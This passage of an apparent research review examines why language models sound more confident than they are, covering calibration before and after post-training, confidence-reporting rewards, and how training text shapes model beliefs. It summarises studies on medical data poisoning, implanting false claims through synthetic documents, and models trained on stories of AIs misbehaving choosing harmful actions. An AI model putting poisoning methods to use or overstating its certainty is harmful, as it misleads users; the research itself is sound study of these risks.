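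The best version of the imitation view predicts the second case, as with the village's founding date. The post-training view does too, but it also predicts that the mismatch will appear or grow after pretraining. If models had no useful internal estimate, neither view would matter much, because a model that hedged more often still wouldn't hedge in the right places.

### Calibration before post-training

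In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, nearly all of them base models. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models' probabilities matched their accuracy well, and calibration generally improved with size. But calibration got much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", apparently because the models were biased against choosing it.

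The team also had models judge their own free-text answers. They showed a model one of its answers, asked whether it was correct, and measured the probability the model gave to "True", which they call P(True). Without worked examples, P(True) stayed close to 50% and was poorly calibrated. With 20 examples, it was fairly well calibrated, and answers that the largest model scored above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general.

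A model might predict its own success just by recognising hard questions. To check, Kadavath and colleagues took two models of similar ability with different pretraining data and trained each to predict which questions it would get right. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. The effect was small, but it suggests that the predictions partly reflect what each model has learned.

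### Why next-token training produces calibration

Multiple-choice questions are a special case because a single token gives the whole answer. To measure confidence in free-text answers, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple (*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, 2025) sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They used the share of samples in the largest group as the measure of the model's confidence.

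They argue that pretraining makes this kind of confidence match accuracy, because a mismatch would leave an easy way to lower the loss. Suppose that a model gives its favourite answer 70% on a set of questions, but the answer is right only 60% of the time. If each question has just one other possible answer, the average loss is

−0.6 log 0.7 − 0.4 log 0.3 ≈ 0.696 nats

Lowering the probability to 60% reduces the loss to about 0.673. Training should produce this improvement if it is simple enough to learn. But the model has to adjust its first few words to suit the answer it is likely to reach, so the argument applies only when the model can predict its own spread of answers before it starts writing.

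Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind is left. They have only partial proofs that training reaches that point, so they also ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even the smallest ones. Calibration was much worse when the models reasoned step by step on maths problems. The theory predicts this, because a model usually can't predict its answer before doing the working.

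This result fits the earlier argument about hedging, because the same loss produces both. Suppose a base model continues a village history ten times and writes "founded in 1847" in four of them and other years in the rest. If it is well calibrated, the most common date will be right in about 40% of such cases. But all ten continuations may state the date plainly, because village histories usually do. The uncertainty appears only in the differences between continuations, and a user normally sees just one.

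### What post-training does to the probabilities

Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested models after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and found that their calibration looked very poor. Using a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed it on three different tests. Temperature is a number that divides a model's scores for the options, and a value above 1 makes the model's probabilities less extreme without changing their order. For a question with two options, a temperature of 2.5 turns 99% into about 86% and 80% into about 64%.

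OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) credits post-training with improving factuality. However, *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) cites the report as evidence that RLHF can make a model's predictions less well calibrated.

Nakkiran's team compared three versions of one Mistral model to see which kind of post-training worsened calibration. The base model and a version post-trained only on example answers were fairly well calibrated, but a version also trained on preferences was clearly worse. This makes sense, since training on example answers uses the same loss as pretraining and preference training doesn't.

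A broader comparison comes from Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They tested six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families before and after post-training. Accuracy rose from 68% to 73% on average, but expected calibration error (ECE) also rose on every measure. These are averages across the six models:

| Measure of confidence | Base model | Post-trained model in chat format |
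|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of options A to D | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Rating in words, from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |

Post-training made every measure worse. But the ratings and percentages that base models gave were already much less accurate than their probabilities, so post-training can't have created the whole gap. This gives the imitation view some support, though base models have had little training in following instructions and may have done the task badly for that reason. The test was also harsh, because models had to rate all four options and three of them were wrong.

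The same study found that post-trained models give higher confidence ratings to an answer when it is presented as the assistant's than when the identical answer is presented as the user's. The difference averaged 18 points when models stated a percentage and the equivalent of 27 when they rated their confidence in words. So part of the overconfidence depends on the assistant's role in a conversation, which is easier to explain by post-training than by web pages.

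Studies disagree on whether post-training harms calibration. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, found that it improved calibration in the Qwen3 family. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested two models from that family and found the opposite, with the smaller model's ECE rising from 0.04 to 0.24. The results probably differ because the two teams measured different things. Sanz-Guerrero's team used the probability of the answer's letter, while Tao's team averaged over every token in a response that included some reasoning, so their measure also depends on how predictable the phrasing is.

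### Using the base model to correct the assistant

If post-training mainly inflates probabilities, the base model's probabilities should show how far to lower them. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same questions to both versions of a model and, without using any correct answers, chose the temperature that brought the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's.

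At first this made the post-trained model underconfident. When the two versions chose different answers, the base model assigned little probability to the post-trained model's choice, which pushed the temperature too high. But the post-trained model was usually the more accurate of the two, so its confidence should have been higher. Luo and colleagues therefore used only questions on which the versions agreed.

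For Gemma 3 12B, this method cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.237 to 0.086 on questions from 57 subjects. A temperature chosen using the correct answers gave a slightly worse ECE of 0.098. The method also worked across companies. Using a Gemma base model reduced the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 0.212 to 0.070 on medical questions.

This is good evidence that much of the miscalibration is a matter of scale, at least on multiple-choice questions. It doesn't show that the corrected probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones well, and the correction doesn't change the assistant's wording.

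### Asking for a number

Users can simply ask a model how sure it is. Tian and colleagues compared the numbers that post-trained models stated with the agreement among ten sampled answers, which they used to estimate the models' probabilities. These are the calibration errors for GPT-4:

| Method | Trivia | Science exams | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
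| One guess with a stated probability | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Four guesses with stated probabilities | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

Stated numbers were better calibrated than agreement in all three columns, and asking for several guesses helped a lot on the two harder sets. The results for Llama 2 were less consistent. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found stated percentages much worse than P(True), but they asked the model to rate every option, including ones it would never have chosen. Tian's team asked only about the model's own guesses.

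A small recent study suggests that current models can give confidence scores that separate their right answers from their wrong ones very well. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 for an answer and a confidence score on the same 99 trivia questions. The scores had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet, close to the maximum of 1. Sadi and colleagues found an AUROC of only 0.56 for the hedges that models used unprompted. The two studies used different models and questions, and Meyer's two models made only 17 errors between them, but the very large gap suggests that models often have information about their own reliability that they leave out of their ordinary wording.

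Confidence scores also depend on how the model is asked for them. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the request but kept the answers fixed, the scores changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and 4% to 9% of them crossed a threshold of 0.8.

Models can express uncertainty in words as well as numbers. In Tao's study of 80 models, hedging was the best-calibrated of three measures, ahead of token probabilities and the numerical confidence the models stated. But the prompt asked the models to express uncertainty, so the study doesn't show how they usually write.

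### Where the stated number comes from

A model might work out its confidence only when asked, or it might form an estimate while answering and retrieve it later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested these possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly using Gemma 3 27B and trivia questions. Their prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break, a request for a confidence rating and a final colon, and the model then gave its rating.

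At each token, every layer of the model computes a list of numbers called activations. These can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones, so the activations at the line break can't reflect the request for a rating. If they already encode confidence, the model must have formed it before the request.

The researchers first used steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to the model's activations. At the line break, they added the pattern that separates high-confidence answers from low-confidence ones, which raised the stated confidence. Adding the reverse pattern lowered it. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25. Steering also worked at the final colon, but in later layers, 30 to 35. It had no effect at the token right after the line break.

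In a patching experiment, researchers replaced the model's activations for the answer with averages from other questions, which lowered its stated confidence to the minimum rating. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought back part of that confidence.

To test whether the line break held confidence in the answer or just the answer's content, the team swapped in activations from a different question. Activations from a low-confidence answer lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised the rating of a low-confidence one. Swaps between two answers with similar confidence had much less effect.

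Finally, they stopped particular tokens from drawing on others. Cutting the final colon off from the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did, so the model wasn't recomputing its confidence at that point. Cutting the colon off from the line break changed up to 21% of ratings, and cutting the line break off from the answer changed about 20%, in earlier layers. The confidence estimate therefore seems to form as the model finishes the answer, become available just after it, and reach the colon later.

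The evidence is weakest for the last step. With a longer prompt, cutting the colon off from the line break made no difference, perhaps because the information could travel through the hundred or more tokens in between.

The stored signal also contains information beyond token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. But stated confidence was slightly worse than the answer's average token probability at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

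The researchers used another model to look for hedges in Gemma's answers and found none, yet Gemma's confidence in those answers ranged from very low to very high. This is a clear case of a model being less sure than it sounds, although the answers were only a few tokens long and left little room for a hedge.

### Does the signal affect what a model does?

A model's internal estimate of its confidence might affect only the number it gives when asked. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether the estimate also affects the decision to answer. Four models answered 1,000 difficult multiple-choice questions, then saw them again with the option of declining.

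The models tended to decline to answer the questions on which they had been least confident. Confidence had about ten times as much effect as the alternatives the researchers considered, such as the question's topic and structure. Steering Gemma 3 27B towards higher confidence made it decline less often, and steering it towards lower confidence made it decline more often. This is strong evidence that the model's confidence estimate causes it to answer or decline.

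The researchers encouraged caution in the prompt, warning that some questions might have no correct option and that it was better to be safe than sorry. Even so, a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, declined only 4% of the questions, and they left it out of their analysis. Someone who asks an assistant about honey gives no such warning and doesn't list declining as an option.

### Training models to report their confidence

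*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that when developers reward only correctness, training does nothing to lower a model's confidence in wrong answers. Developers can fix this by including the model's stated confidence in the reward.

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave a model a reward of 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one, where p is its stated confidence. If the answer has a probability r of being right, the average reward is

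r(2p − p²) − (1 − r)p² = 2rp − p²

which is highest when p equals r. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% earns 0.09 on average, while stating 90% loses 0.27.

Training with this reward cut ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of the model's errors with a stated confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. The researchers found that the overall structure of the model's activations had changed little, and they conclude that training sharpened a signal the model already had. This fits with Kumaran's results.

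Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) at Cohere asked for confidence twice in *CALIBER*, once before the model reasoned about a problem and once after it answered. The reward compared the first number with the share of the model's sampled answers that were right, and the second with whether that particular answer was right. The team trained only on maths problems, then also tested the models on other subjects. These results are for the second number from a model with 7 billion parameters:

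| Training | Maths ECE | Maths AUROC | Trivia ECE | Trivia AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning on problems | 0.208 | 0.644 | 0.276 | 0.763 |
| Reward for correctness only | 0.211 | 0.502 | 0.317 | 0.674 |
| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.082 | 0.809 |

When the model was rewarded only for correctness, its confidence on maths problems was no better than chance at picking out errors. Every model in the table had the same pretraining, so the results are direct evidence that post-training can remove or strengthen the link between stated confidence and accuracy. CALIBER's accuracy on maths was within a percentage point of that of the model trained only for correctness.

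The improvement on trivia is encouraging because the model learned to report its confidence by training on a different kind of question. But on SimpleQA, a much harder set of factual questions, the model got only about 5% right, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was still 0.296.

Both methods train a number, but users mostly read sentences. In a second method, closer to ordinary wording, Guo and colleagues trained a model to write a marker of uncertainty in the middle of its reasoning. The rewards were 5 for a right answer without the marker, 3.5 for a right answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it and −2 for a wrong answer without it. Using the marker therefore gives a higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is below about 57%. Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that came with the marker rose from 38% to 59%, and accuracy rose from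 18% to 29%. A developer could presumably use similar rewards for words like "probably" if the training questions had known answers.

### Sincere confidence in common mistakes

A well-calibrated model can still be confident in errors that its training text repeats. Suppose that 95% of web pages agree on one claim about each of 100 topics, and that the common claim is right for 95 of the topics. A base model that gives the common claim a probability of 95% every time is perfectly calibrated across the 100 topics, but it gives the five false claims the same probability as the true ones. If one of the five is that cane sugar makes honey grainy, the model's confident tone in repeating it matches its internal estimate.

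Tian's results are consistent with this, since GPT-4's stated probabilities were much less well calibrated on TruthfulQA than on trivia. Kadavath and colleagues, however, found that large base models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA when given the possible answers. A model may pick the right answer when it is listed next to the myth, but still confidently produce the myth without options to choose from. The two studies used different models, so post-training could also explain part of the gap.

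Meyer and colleagues tested whether mistakes recurred by having each model answer every question three more times. Four of DeepSeek's nine errors appeared in all three new answers, as did two of Sonnet's eight. Checking for inconsistent answers would have missed all six, including a false claim about where ambulances originated.

The true share of repeated mistakes is very uncertain because there were so few errors. For DeepSeek, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 79%. Three matching answers also don't prove that a model is nearly certain, since a model that gives a particular wrong answer 80% of the time will give it three times in a row about half the time. The study did not trace any of the errors to training pages, so they may not have come from misconceptions on the web.

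Some apparent overconfidence also comes from mistakes in the test. If the answer key is wrong, a confident right answer is counted as an overconfident error. Meyer and colleagues checked every answer marked wrong and found that seven were right. They also removed a disputed question about the origin of French fries.

If content farms copy the same false claim onto thousands of pages, a model could become overconfident in that claim. Getting the model to report its confidence more accurately wouldn't fix this, because its stated confidence would already match its internal estimate. Training with rewards like CALIBER's might help, but as *Position* (2026) notes, a model can't determine by itself whether its answers are right, so this training needs an outside source of truth. The training could make a model less sure about obscure dates, which it often gets wrong. It would be harder to make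 the model less sure about a popular misconception, because the model may be unable to distinguish it from a well-known fact.

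## What happens when the training text is changed on purpose

Researchers can avoid most of the problems of tracing answers to documents by changing the training text and testing the resulting model. If two models differ only in part of their training text, any consistent difference between them must come from that text. Researchers have done this with social media posts, medical misinformation, state media and stories about AI, but apparently not with the tone of explanatory web pages. In the closest result, fine-tuning gave small models ChatGPT's confident style but not its knowledge.

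### Copying ChatGPT's style

In 2023 many developers were training open models on ChatGPT's answers, hoping to copy its abilities cheaply. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested how well this worked. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT answers that people had posted online.

About 70 crowdworkers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the imitation answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and other abilities, the imitation models did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. Training on more of ChatGPT's answers didn't help, but starting from a larger model did.

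In one example, ChatGPT and the best imitation model answered a question about two machine-learning methods. Both gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary. The imitation model's answer sounded just as authoritative as ChatGPT's, but it was entirely wrong, while ChatGPT's was mostly right.

This is the clearest case of a model learning a confident style without the knowledge to justify it, and it fits the best version of the imitation view. ChatGPT presumably had the knowledge behind much of what it stated plainly, but the smaller models learned to write the same way about things they had no knowledge of, such as the village's founding date.

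Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned models on an assistant's answers, though, whereas web explainers enter earlier in training and in a different format. They compared the style of the answers automatically, partly by having GPT-4 judge whether the tone was authoritative. But they didn't count epistemic markers, measure calibration or train a comparison model on hedged versions of the same answers.

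### Accurate text can also cause errors

If copying a better-informed writer causes overconfidence, then accurate training text should cause errors when it contains facts the model hasn't learned. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested this with three models of about 7 billion parameters, which wrote biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms. Some versions trained on Wikipedia text and others on the model's own writing. The researchers removed claims from the training text in one of two ways. They either checked the claims against Wikipedia or used a probe of the model's internal activations to estimate which claims the model believed. These are the results for Mistral's biographies:

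| Fine-tuning text | Claims that Wikipedia supported | Claims per biography | Requests declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Wikipedia, keeping claims the model seemed to believe | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32.2% |
| Model's own writing, keeping claims Wikipedia supported | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Model's own writing, keeping claims it seemed to believe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

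The training text behind the last row was less accurate than Wikipedia but produced the most accurate model. The same method came first in all nine combinations of model and subject, though once by only 0.1 points. Shorter answers probably explain much of the improvement over the original model, but they can't explain the differences among the fine-tuned versions, which wrote biographies of about the same length and declined similar numbers of requests.

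Training a model to state facts it hasn't already learned can make it less reliable, even when those facts are true. The experiment changed which claims were in the text without changing how confidently they were stated. It measured accuracy and refusals but did not measure hedging or calibration. The method would also be hard to use in pretraining, because a new model has not yet learned anything to filter the text against.

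### Teaching a model to doubt itself

Fine-tuning can also change how much doubt a model expresses about things it knows. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on a few hundred short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Some models were trained on reactions written as if by someone who felt incapable, and others on reactions to the same events written as if by someone who felt capable. The "incapable" models were about three to six times as likely to say "I don't know" to factual questions that they could answer correctly. The researchers found this in all five sets of models they tested.

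Reactions to a late bus contain no information about how often a model is right, so this result is strong evidence that training can change how much doubt a model expresses independently of what it knows. But the experiment measured refusals, and a model might decline to answer more often without hedging the answers it does give.

Wu and colleagues also varied who the reactions were attributed to. On a questionnaire about beliefs, training moved Llama 3.1 8B's choices by 22.0 percentage points when the reactions were the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were the thoughts of someone called Sam, and 11.2 when they were examples on a worksheet. Web pages are also other people's writing, so if tone works the same way, explainers would still affect an assistant's tone, but less than its own example answers do.

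### Popular and sensational posts

The best-known experiment on low-quality web text is *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, in which Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued the pretraining of four finished assistants on posts from Twitter/X. They defined junk in two ways. The first was short posts with more than 500 likes, reposts and replies, compared with long posts that had none. The second was posts that GPT-4o-mini judged superficial or attention-seeking, including exaggerated claims and clickbait, compared with better posts. Each model then went through a short round of instruction tuning.

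They also varied the share of junk for one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. The table gives its scores on difficult school science questions, answered step by step, and on finding the most common words in a long text.

| Share of junk | Science, popular posts | Common words, popular posts | Science, sensational posts | Common words, sensational posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1 | 83.7 | 76.6 | 96.8 |
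| 20% | 71.2 | 83.3 | 77.6 | 96.0 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 61.8 | 77.3 | 97.3 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 62.7 | 77.6 | 94.7 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 52.3 | 67.7 | 68.2 |

The sensational posts are closer to content-farm writing, and almost all of their harm disappeared when better posts made up 20% of the mixture. Pretraining data is far more varied than that mixture, so these results give little reason to expect similar damage from content farms.

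Popular posts did more harm, mostly because the model began to answer without reasoning first. It gave no reasoning in 84% of its failures on the science questions. The posts were short, so the model again seems to have copied their form.

Xing and colleagues then tried to repair the model. Asking it to review its own reasoning raised its error rate. After six rounds of feedback from GPT-4o-mini, it skipped reasoning at roughly the normal rate. Further training helped less. Even with 4.8 times as many tokens of instruction data as junk, the gap with the original model on the science questions narrowed only from 20 points to 17.3.

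This shows that ordinary instruction tuning doesn't always remove a habit learned from web text. But these models learned the habit after their original post-training, whereas models normally see content-farm text before it. The benchmarks didn't measure calibration or how certain the answers sounded. The model's narcissism score on a multiple-choice personality test rose from 21.9 to 47.0 when it was trained on popular posts, but such a test is a poor guide to how certain a model's answers sound.

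### How much false text does it take?

Even a very small amount of false training text can affect a model. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the training tokens, or one in 100,000, with medical misinformation. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful answers increased by 4.8% while scores on standard benchmarks stayed the same, so a developer who checked only those benchmarks would have missed the problem.

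The earlier rough estimate for inaccurate explainers, 0.27% of web text, is 270 times the 0.001% share of misinformation that Alber's team planted. The comparison is a little misleading because the planted misinformation was all medical, while content-farm errors are spread over many subjects. The experiment also tested what the models said, so its results don't show whether they sounded more confident.

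Text can also influence models because it is plentiful and free to copy. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched CulturaX, an open training collection, for news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found long matching passages in 1.64% of its Chinese documents, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so most of this text had spread elsewhere.

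Researchers tested the effect by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2 13B on Chinese text and then giving it standard English post-training. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave more favourable answers about China's government than the original model almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same topics had a smaller effect, as did random Chinese web pages. Llama 2 had seen little Chinese before, which probably made it easier to influence.

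Content farms, like state media, produce large amounts of text that anyone can copy. But they don't coordinate on a message, so they would have a similar effect only where many of them repeat the same error. The study measured how favourable the answers were, not their confidence or calibration.

Slocum and colleagues, whose false claim about baking temperatures came up earlier, estimated that models typically begin to accept an implanted claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 synthetic documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. Models trained on 40,000 paraphrases of a single text repeated the claim when asked about it directly, but they used it much less in related tasks than models trained on 40,000 varied documents did. When content farms copy a false claim from one another in similar words, the claim might therefore produce wrong answers to direct questions without affecting much else.

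When a user pushes back, models abandon claims from a prompt more easily than claims they learned from training documents. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found this even after training models to adopt whatever facts their prompt contained.

### Does the wording of a false claim matter?

Slocum and colleagues also edited their false documents to see which features made models believe them. Making the documents consistent with one another and having them support the claim more directly increased belief a lot, while making them more realistic increased it much less. Belief was the same whether the documents named well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none, which is some evidence against the view that models learn whom to trust. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened belief somewhat, but it also made the documents more generic.

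Directness is related to tone but isn't the same thing, since a document can support a claim indirectly without hedging it. The researchers didn't test hedges separately.

Hedging a false claim in a prompt can make a model less likely to accept it. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) took questions that one model could otherwise answer and added notes arguing for a wrong answer. Assertive wording raised the model's error rate by 16 points more than hedged wording did, and by 27 points more when the note included a reason. If training works similarly, a hedged false explainer would do less harm than an assertive one, even if the hedging had no effect on the model's own tone.

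### What survives post-training

A habit learned from web text can influence an assistant only if it survives post-training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a different kind of behaviour does. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, changing only the text about AI. They then had the models choose between a safe and a harmful action in thousands of invented situations.

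| Training text | Harmful choices before post-training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% |
| 1% added documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% |
| 1% added documents about AIs behaving well | 9% |

The documents about well-behaved AIs also reduced harmful choices from 40% to 6% in situations that the documents didn't cover. Every model then went through the same post-training, with about 2 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When the models were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on ordinary text made harmful choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on documents about well-behaved AIs. The gap had shrunk from 36 points to 25.

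This study is the best evidence that a small share of pretraining text can affect a finished assistant. However, the added documents described how AIs behave, which an explainer about honey doesn't do, and the study didn't measure tone or calibration.

Testing only base models can be misleading. In one result, a model trained on text about badly behaved AIs behaved worse than the ordinary model before post-training but better afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for post-training to target. Heavy exposure to overconfident text could conceivably have the same effect.

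### An experiment on tone

None of these experiments changed how confidently a text was written while keeping its claims the same. An experiment could test this by training otherwise identical models on versions of the same explainers that differ only in how confidently they are written.

| Version | Example |
|---|---|
| Assertive, accurate | "Honey turns grainy because glucose comes out of solution." |
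| Assertive, false | "Honey turns grainy because producers add cane sugar." |
| Hedged, accurate | "Honey probably turns grainy because glucose comes out of solution." |
| Hedged, false | "Honey probably turns grainy because producers add cane sugar." |
| Matched | Half the claims accurate and assertive, half false and hedged |

The assertive versions should use plain statements, because most explainers do. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of models' explanations, offers a partial template. It varied the tone by swapping a few words and assigned tones at random, whether or not an explanation contained an error. But its confident tone used phrases like "without doubt", and its neutral tone used "likely", which is a hedge.

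For the matched version, researchers could adapt the instructions in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026). These have a model word each sentence to express a given level of confidence without changing any factual claim. People would still need to check a sample, since Belem and colleagues found that models often change the certainty of a text when they rewrite it.

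The matched version also needs a control that the other four don't provide. Unlike them, it mixes true claims with false ones and plain claims with hedged ones, and either difference could affect the model. A shuffled version would contain the same mixture but assign the hedges at random, so it would differ from the matched version only in the link between tone and truth.

Hedges add words, so researchers would have to pad the shorter versions with ordinary web text to keep token counts equal. The models should also have the same size, remaining training text and post-training, including a stage based on preferences.

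The test questions should cover subjects that the explainers don't. If the explainers are about food and gardening, the questions could be about geography and medicine. A model that learned false claims about honey will give wrong answers about honey, but every model will have been trained on the same text about geography. Differences in tone between the models' geography answers would have to come from a general habit.

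### Measuring the result

The simplest way to measure how often the models hedge is with a word list. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) provides a list of hedges, such as "might" and "perhaps", and boosters, such as "clearly". Its method ignores a marker if a word like "not" appears among the three tokens before it, so "not clearly" doesn't count as a booster. Answers with no counted markers would be classed as plain statements.

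A language model could also score each answer's assertiveness from 0 to 1, as in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). That study's prompt gives the maximum score to an answer that avoids the question, so researchers would have to count refusals separately.

Yule's Y would show whether hedges help a reader find the wrong answers, but measuring it well takes many questions. Suppose an assistant hedges 5% of its answers, and 45% of its hedged answers and 29% of its unhedged ones are wrong. Y is then about 0.17. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error would be about 0.14, so the range would barely exclude zero. With 10,000 questions, the margin would be about 0.04.

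Researchers should measure expected calibration error (ECE) using three separate measures of a model's confidence: the agreement among its sampled answers, the percentages it states and its wording. To turn wording into a number, they could ask readers beforehand what percentage of confidence a plain statement conveys.

Expected calibration error (ECE) isn't enough by itself to show whether a model's tone tracks its accuracy. An overconfident model could lower its ECE by adding "probably" to every answer, which wouldn't help readers tell which answers are wrong.

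Researchers should make all of these measurements before and after post-training. They should also have the models answer each question in two formats, as an assistant's reply to a user and as the continuation of a web page, because a model might well learn to hedge in one format but not the other.

### What each view predicts

These are the predictions for finished assistants answering questions on unseen subjects:

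| Version | Imitation | Post-training | Learned trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive, accurate | Few hedges, low Y | Few hedges, same Y as the rest | Little change in tone; plain explainers gain trust |
| Assertive, false | Few hedges, low Y | Few hedges, same Y as the rest | Little change in tone; plain explainers lose trust |
| Hedged, accurate | Many hedges, low Y | Few hedges, same Y as the rest | Little change in tone; hedged explainers gain trust |
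| Hedged, false | Many hedges, low Y | Few hedges, same Y as the rest | Little change in tone; hedged explainers lose trust |
| Matched | Some hedges, highest Y | Few hedges, same Y as the rest | Plain claims gain trust and hedged ones lose it; Y may rise |

If the post-training view is right, the base models may differ, but the same post-training should make them alike and raise ECE by a similar amount in every version. If the imitation view is right, the differences in tone should persist, though perhaps in weaker form, as in Tice's experiment. ECE based on sampled answers should then be similar for all the base models, since next-token training tends to calibrate answer probabilities whatever the tone, but ECE based on wording should differ.

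The learned-trust view is mainly about which claims a model accepts, so it needs a further test. After the main training, researchers could briefly train each model on new explainers, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues did with their tagged definitions. If the view is right, a model first trained on false assertive explainers should accept new assertive claims less readily than a model first trained on accurate assertive explainers.

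Comparing the two assertive versions tests the narrow version of the claim, which is about content farms in particular. If both produce the same tone and the same Y, accurate reference pages make models sound as sure as careless explainers do, and the narrow claim fails. If Y is lower after training on the false version, inaccurate explainers do some harm that accurate pages don't.

A high Y in the matched version could mean that the model has learned to hedge when it is unsure, or that it has learned that a false claim usually follows the word "probably". In the second case, it would sometimes hedge without good reason and then give a wrong answer to a question it could have got right. Researchers could check for this by inserting "probably" at the start of the model's answers, much as Zhou and colleagues did with GPT-3, and seeing whether accuracy falls.

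### What it would cost

Each of Tice's training runs took about 20,000 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip, so six full runs, including the shuffled version, would take about 120,000 hours. But Tice and colleagues found that adding their documents only in about the last 10% of base training gave most of the benefit. If all six models shared their first 500 billion tokens and differed only in the last 50 billion, the total would be about 29,000 hours, assuming training time is proportional to the number of tokens.

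The explainers themselves would be fairly cheap to generate. If they made up 10% of the final stage, about the share of explanatory formats in Wettig's collection, each version would need 5 billion tokens. Slocum and colleagues paid about $16 for 20 million tokens of synthetic documents with their cheapest model, so each version would cost about $4,000 at that rate.

Adding the explainers only late in training would probably exaggerate their effect, because late text can have more influence than the same text spread throughout. If the explainers' tone made no difference even then, that would be strong evidence against the imitation view. Researchers would need to confirm a positive result by spreading the explainers throughout pretraining.
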